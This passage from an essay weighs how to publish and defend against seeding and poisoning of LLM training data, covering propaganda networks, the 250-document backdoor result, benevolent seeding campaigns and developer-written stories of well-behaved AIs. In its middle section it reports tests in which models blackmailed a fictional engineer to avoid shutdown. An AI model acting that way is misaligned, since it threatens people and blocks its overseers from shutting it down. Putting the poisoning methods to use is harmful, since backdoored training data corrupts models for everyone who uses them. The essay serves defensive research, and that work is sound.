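Developers need to know that the articles are absent from Common Crawl and that the paid press releases are present. The reason for the difference is less useful to them, though it could help them predict which other networks' content will get into Common Crawl. Most developers would have lost little if DFRLab had left out the reason, but other researchers would have found the result harder to check and build on.

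Audits may help an operator more by measuring his results. A seeder can rarely tell whether his pages have influenced a model, but watchdogs test popular chatbots and publish the results. NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in a third of answers was valuable publicity for the network's operators, and a contractor who wanted more money could show it to his sponsors. Bad results are useful too. After learning that Llama reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, its operators could change their methods or give up on training data.

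Disclosure gives defenders the names of the sites, which are hard to collect without sustained investigation. DFRLab could sample the Pravda network's output because the organisation CheckFirst maintains a public dashboard of it. With a list like that, a developer can start excluding pages immediately. An operator who reads the list learns that he needs new web addresses, but he still has to set them up and get crawlers to visit them. So exclusion lists probably favour defenders, even though they are never complete.

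Exaggeration has no comparable benefit. DFRLab writes that successful poisoners achieve "the permanent compromise of an AI tool with little chance of detection". Its tests showed that a model could recite an RT article and some press releases, which is far from a permanent compromise. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an overstated danger doesn't strictly qualify, but it can attract attackers just as effectively. It also encourages defenders to spend money on the wrong problem.

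### Warnings, proofs and recipes

Publications about seeding range from warnings that somebody might try it, through proofs that some version of it works, to instructions for doing it. *I'm worried about adversarial training data* is mostly a warning, and its author withheld some working prompts. An experienced propagandist learns almost nothing from a warning. Developers don't gain much from one either, because they have many other problems and can't judge from a warning alone how urgent this one is.

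A published experiment helps both attackers and defenders more than a general warning does. The 250-document result makes an attack look feasible, which may persuade someone to try it. It also shows developers that a defence designed to catch poisoning at 0.1 percent of the corpus could miss a successful backdoor. Researchers can test new defences against the experiment and compare their results, which a warning doesn't allow.

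A recipe mostly helps people who want to act but lack the skill. Developers need examples of poisoned text to test their filters, but a research team can supply those privately. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reported that poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific work, and its researchers took this private approach. They kept the poisoned data off the public internet, put it behind a password and required anyone who wanted it to contact them. The paper also recommended countermeasures.

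Withholding the details may only delay their discovery. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own, partly to show that partial publication was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a paper without code often leads others to do further work that makes the method easier to use. Delay still helps if developers use it to prepare, as some dataset maintainers did after hearing from Carlini and colleagues, but it helps much less when nobody has a defence to prepare.

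The literature on benevolent seeding includes all of these kinds of publication, and most of it does little for defenders. Gwern's and Cowen's appeals draw attention to the method without giving developers a list of suspicious sites or an effect to test for. In terms of misuse, they can do some harm and hardly any good, though the harm is probably small because the best-known propagandists had already started. Shevlane and Dafoe stress that security is only one consideration, so an essay that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for other reasons.

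Tice and colleagues' experiments are a proof of concept that developers can use by adding examples of well-behaved AIs to their own training data. The animal advocates' guide to wording comes closest to a recipe, because it lists the features of style campaigners should use. The effects it reports were small, but it contains almost nothing developers could use to defend themselves.

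## Ways to promote good training text without spreading a method

People who want models to learn from better text can give it to developers, ask developers to write it, or write well themselves without saying anything about AI. None of these requires publishing a guide or recruiting volunteers. Researchers can also choose how much to release and whom to tell first.

| Choice | What it keeps from manipulators | What the seeder gives up | Who can check the work |
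|---|---|---|---|
| Give text to developers privately | Finished examples to copy | Control over whether anyone uses it | The developer |
| Ask developers to write it | A public campaign to imitate | Most of the say over content | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes |
| Publish results but withhold data and recipes | Ready-made tools, though not the idea | Easy replication and follow-up work | Teams that can afford to repeat the experiment |
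| Warn developers before the public | A head start | Time | Developers first, then everyone |
| Write sincerely without promoting the tactic | Publicity for the method | Recruits | Any reader can check the claims, but not the aim |
| Do everything openly, with labels | Very little | Influence over developers who filter out labelled text | Everyone |

### Giving text to developers

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's organisation, runs a writing contest with Sentient Futures, and the two groups plan to offer the entries to AI companies. Entrants type a prompt about animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI systems, and a language model writes an essay or story in which AI protects non-humans. The site varies the plot, style, setting and species, then cleans up common faults of machine writing. Anyone can generate as many pieces as they like without logging in.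 Software runs each piece through a small Llama model and scores how strongly it activates patterns that the organisers associate with compassion. The highest-scoring pieces compete for $5,000 in prizes.

The organisers want to assemble the best pieces into packets for midtraining, the stage just after the main part of pretraining. A developer could read a packet, try it on a small model and decide not to use it. Developers have no such clear choice when someone seeds text on the open web. Midtraining is also one of the stages at which Tice and colleagues got large effects from relatively little text.

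The same advantages would attract saboteurs. Anthropic argued that poisoners' main difficulty is getting text they control into a developer's corpus. A company that accepted donations would remove that difficulty for anyone who could pass as a well-meaning donor. If the 250-document result carries over to midtraining, a few hundred bad documents could install a simple backdoor even within a very large donation. A developer would need to know who supplied the text and inspect it more closely than an ordinary web page. The contest offers some protection because entrants control only the prompt. But its topic check lets most prompts through, and the score measures an association with compassion, so a moving story full of false claims could score well.

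The contest also hides little from manipulators. It displays entries in a public gallery, where crawlers may collect them even if every developer declines the packets. Organisers who wanted only to donate entries to developers could put the collection behind a password, publish a random sample, and explain who produced it and why. Critics could then judge the content, though they would have to trust that the sample was fair.

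Developers may not want donated training text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh do not expect AI companies to use the documents from their experiments, but they hope the results will encourage companies to produce better ones.

### Asking developers to write it

Some AI safety writers want leading companies to generate millions of stories and other documents in which AI systems help and protect humans. They also want the companies to filter hostile portrayals of AI out of pretraining data, or at least give them less weight.

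Anthropic already writes stories of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded to tests in which its models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on machine-written documents about the values it wants Claude to have and stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. One collection held about 12,000 stories, or roughly 30 million tokens, which is about a twentieth of what Silverbook's 5,000 novels would contain at the length he used to estimate their cost. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents about Claude's values lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the post's methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

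A developer can also compare different versions of its text, which outsiders can't do on the model they hope to influence. Kutasov's team built a set of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas, and training on it reduced misbehaviour in tests to about 1 percent. When the team skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its stated values, the rate was 19 percent. Developers can look for side effects too. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. A developer could adjust the mix of training data in response, but people who publish on the web would probably never learn of the loss.

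Kutasov and colleagues describe their steps in detail, so this approach doesn't keep the method secret. But the details are of little use to a propagandist who doesn't control a model's training.

The proposal to filter out hostile portrayals of AI is weaker. Tice and colleagues improved behaviour more by adding good examples than by filtering alone. They suggest that a model trained on almost no examples of AIs in high-stakes situations may not learn what makes a harmful action harmful. Their good examples often showed an AI considering such an action and rejecting it. A broad filter would also remove sincere warnings about AI, and the companies being criticised would decide which warnings to remove. Tice and colleagues do see a case for filtering narrower categories of text, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

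Leaving companies to write the training text makes the work harder for outsiders to check. For example, Kutasov's team reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike its training, though, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who saw only the test result would have thought the problem solved. Anthropic published the comparison, but another company might not. A company could also use training text to promote its owner's politics.

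Publishing the values behind the training text helps somewhat. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the character and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic says the document directly shapes how Claude behaves. Outsiders can read it and object, but they can't tell from it whether the thousands of documents that models wrote based on it are faithful to it. A company that wanted outside scrutiny would need to publish samples of those documents too.

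Relying on developers also works badly for causes they neglect, such as animal welfare, and asking them politely may not change that. But animal advocates could argue publicly for different wording in a document such as Claude's constitution. This would teach propagandists nothing about seeding, and people who disagreed could reply.

### What researchers release

Souly and colleagues published the 250-document result but withheld their code and data, whose release might have made such attacks easier. UK AISI, the British government institute that took part, released the work to raise awareness and prompt developers to protect their models. Withholding the code probably made attacks only a little less convenient, since the number was public. It also made repeating the work less convenient for other researchers, but the cost of training 72 models is a bigger obstacle. Sharing a few of the poisoned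 models would probably help most with testing defences, and an attacker could do little with them.

Graf and colleagues released code for estimating how much planted text survives a developer's data pipeline, but they tested the posting step only on simulated sites. The release seems more useful to defenders, because a large company can run the code on its private filters, while an outsider can run it only on public ones.

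Tice and colleagues were the most open, releasing their test questions, about 11 billion tokens of documents depicting both well-behaved and misbehaving AIs, and models that differ only in their AI-related training text. Sceptics can therefore examine the models without paying to train them. A saboteur could reuse the many documents about misbehaving AIs, but a developer who has the originals can easily recognise copies. Accidental harm is more likely, because if crawlers collect the files, future models may train on the bad examples and the test questions, which would also make the test less reliable. Putting the files behind a password, or adding a standard marker that lets developers filter them out, would reduce that risk without making the work much harder to check.

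Brazilek and Tidmarsh released their models and documents and printed the template that generated the documents. Of the three, the template is the closest to a recipe that campaigners could reuse. Readers can also use it to trace the documents' apparently invented findings to the team's instructions, which a short description of the method could easily have left out. A few hundred sample documents would have exposed the same problem while giving less help to someone who wanted to mass-produce such text, and the team could have given the template to other researchers on request.

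Researchers also have to decide whether to warn developers before publishing. Souly and colleagues don't mention notifying other companies in their ethics statement, though Anthropic knew the result because its own staff took part. Graf's team likewise included a researcher from the Allen Institute for AI, which produces Dolma 3, the pipeline the team studied. A developer with staff on the research team learns the result early, but its competitors need a separate warning. Delaying publication to warn them is most worthwhile when they can change something specific, such as extraction software that treats strangers' comments as part of an article.

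### Secrecy and accountability

An animal charity worried about copycats could seed the web secretly. This would teach propagandists nothing, but the charity would be behaving much as they do. Readers wouldn't know who was behind the text, opponents couldn't answer the campaign, and nobody outside the charity would be looking for harm. Other researchers can investigate the side effects of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents because the team published them. A secret campaign might have similar effects for years without anyone tracing them to their source. If a journalist exposed the charity, propagandists would have a much better excuse for their own seeding than any newspaper column has given them.

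Another advantage of openness is that an honest seeder can label his text, which a manipulator usually can't risk. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that developers needn't deceive a model for synthetic documents to influence it, and their own models learned from documents that were obviously synthetic. Kutasov's team made its stories clearly fictional, and they still improved the model's behaviour. In both cases the researchers put the text directly into training, so labelled web pages might have less effect. But the evidence suggests that a label wouldn't stop a model from learning from the text. It would let a developer find the text and remove it, which a manipulator has to avoid. Someone who believes his text improves models should be willing to let developers judge it.

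Most web pages carry no label, so developers can't treat unlabelled text as suspect, and a propagandist can always lie about who wrote an article. Software that extracts the main text of a page can also easily drop a notice at the bottom, so seeders who want developers to see the label would have to put it in the body of each document or publish a list of the pages they seeded.

The argument for restraint is that good text can improve a model whether or not anyone advertises the tactic, while publicity can't be withdrawn. If Anthropic can get useful results from about 30 million tokens that it generates and tests itself, thousands of volunteers writing about kindly AIs add little, but other causes can learn from the campaign to recruit them how to organise their own.

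A writer can avoid secrecy by signing her work, citing her sources and answering her critics, without telling newspaper readers that doing the same might influence chatbots. She loses any recruits the announcement would have brought, but this matters little if companies already write plenty of text on her subject, as they do on how an AI should behave. It matters more for animal welfare or the history of a small town, where hardly anyone may write unless asked. Even then, she could ask vets or local historians to write for human readers, who would benefit anyway, without mentioning AI. Some people who care only about influencing models would not take part.

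A coordinated campaign needs to state its possible effect on AI, because a reader can't tell from one page that a group has arranged hundreds of others with the same aim. A single signed essay doesn't need such a statement, since readers can judge it as they would any other. Besides disclosure, Brazilek and Tidmarsh want many different groups to help decide which values models learn. A campaign can't arrange that alone, but it can state who pays for it, what it hopes to change, how much it has published and where. Developers would then know which pages to examine, and propagandists would learn little about how to generate or word their own text.
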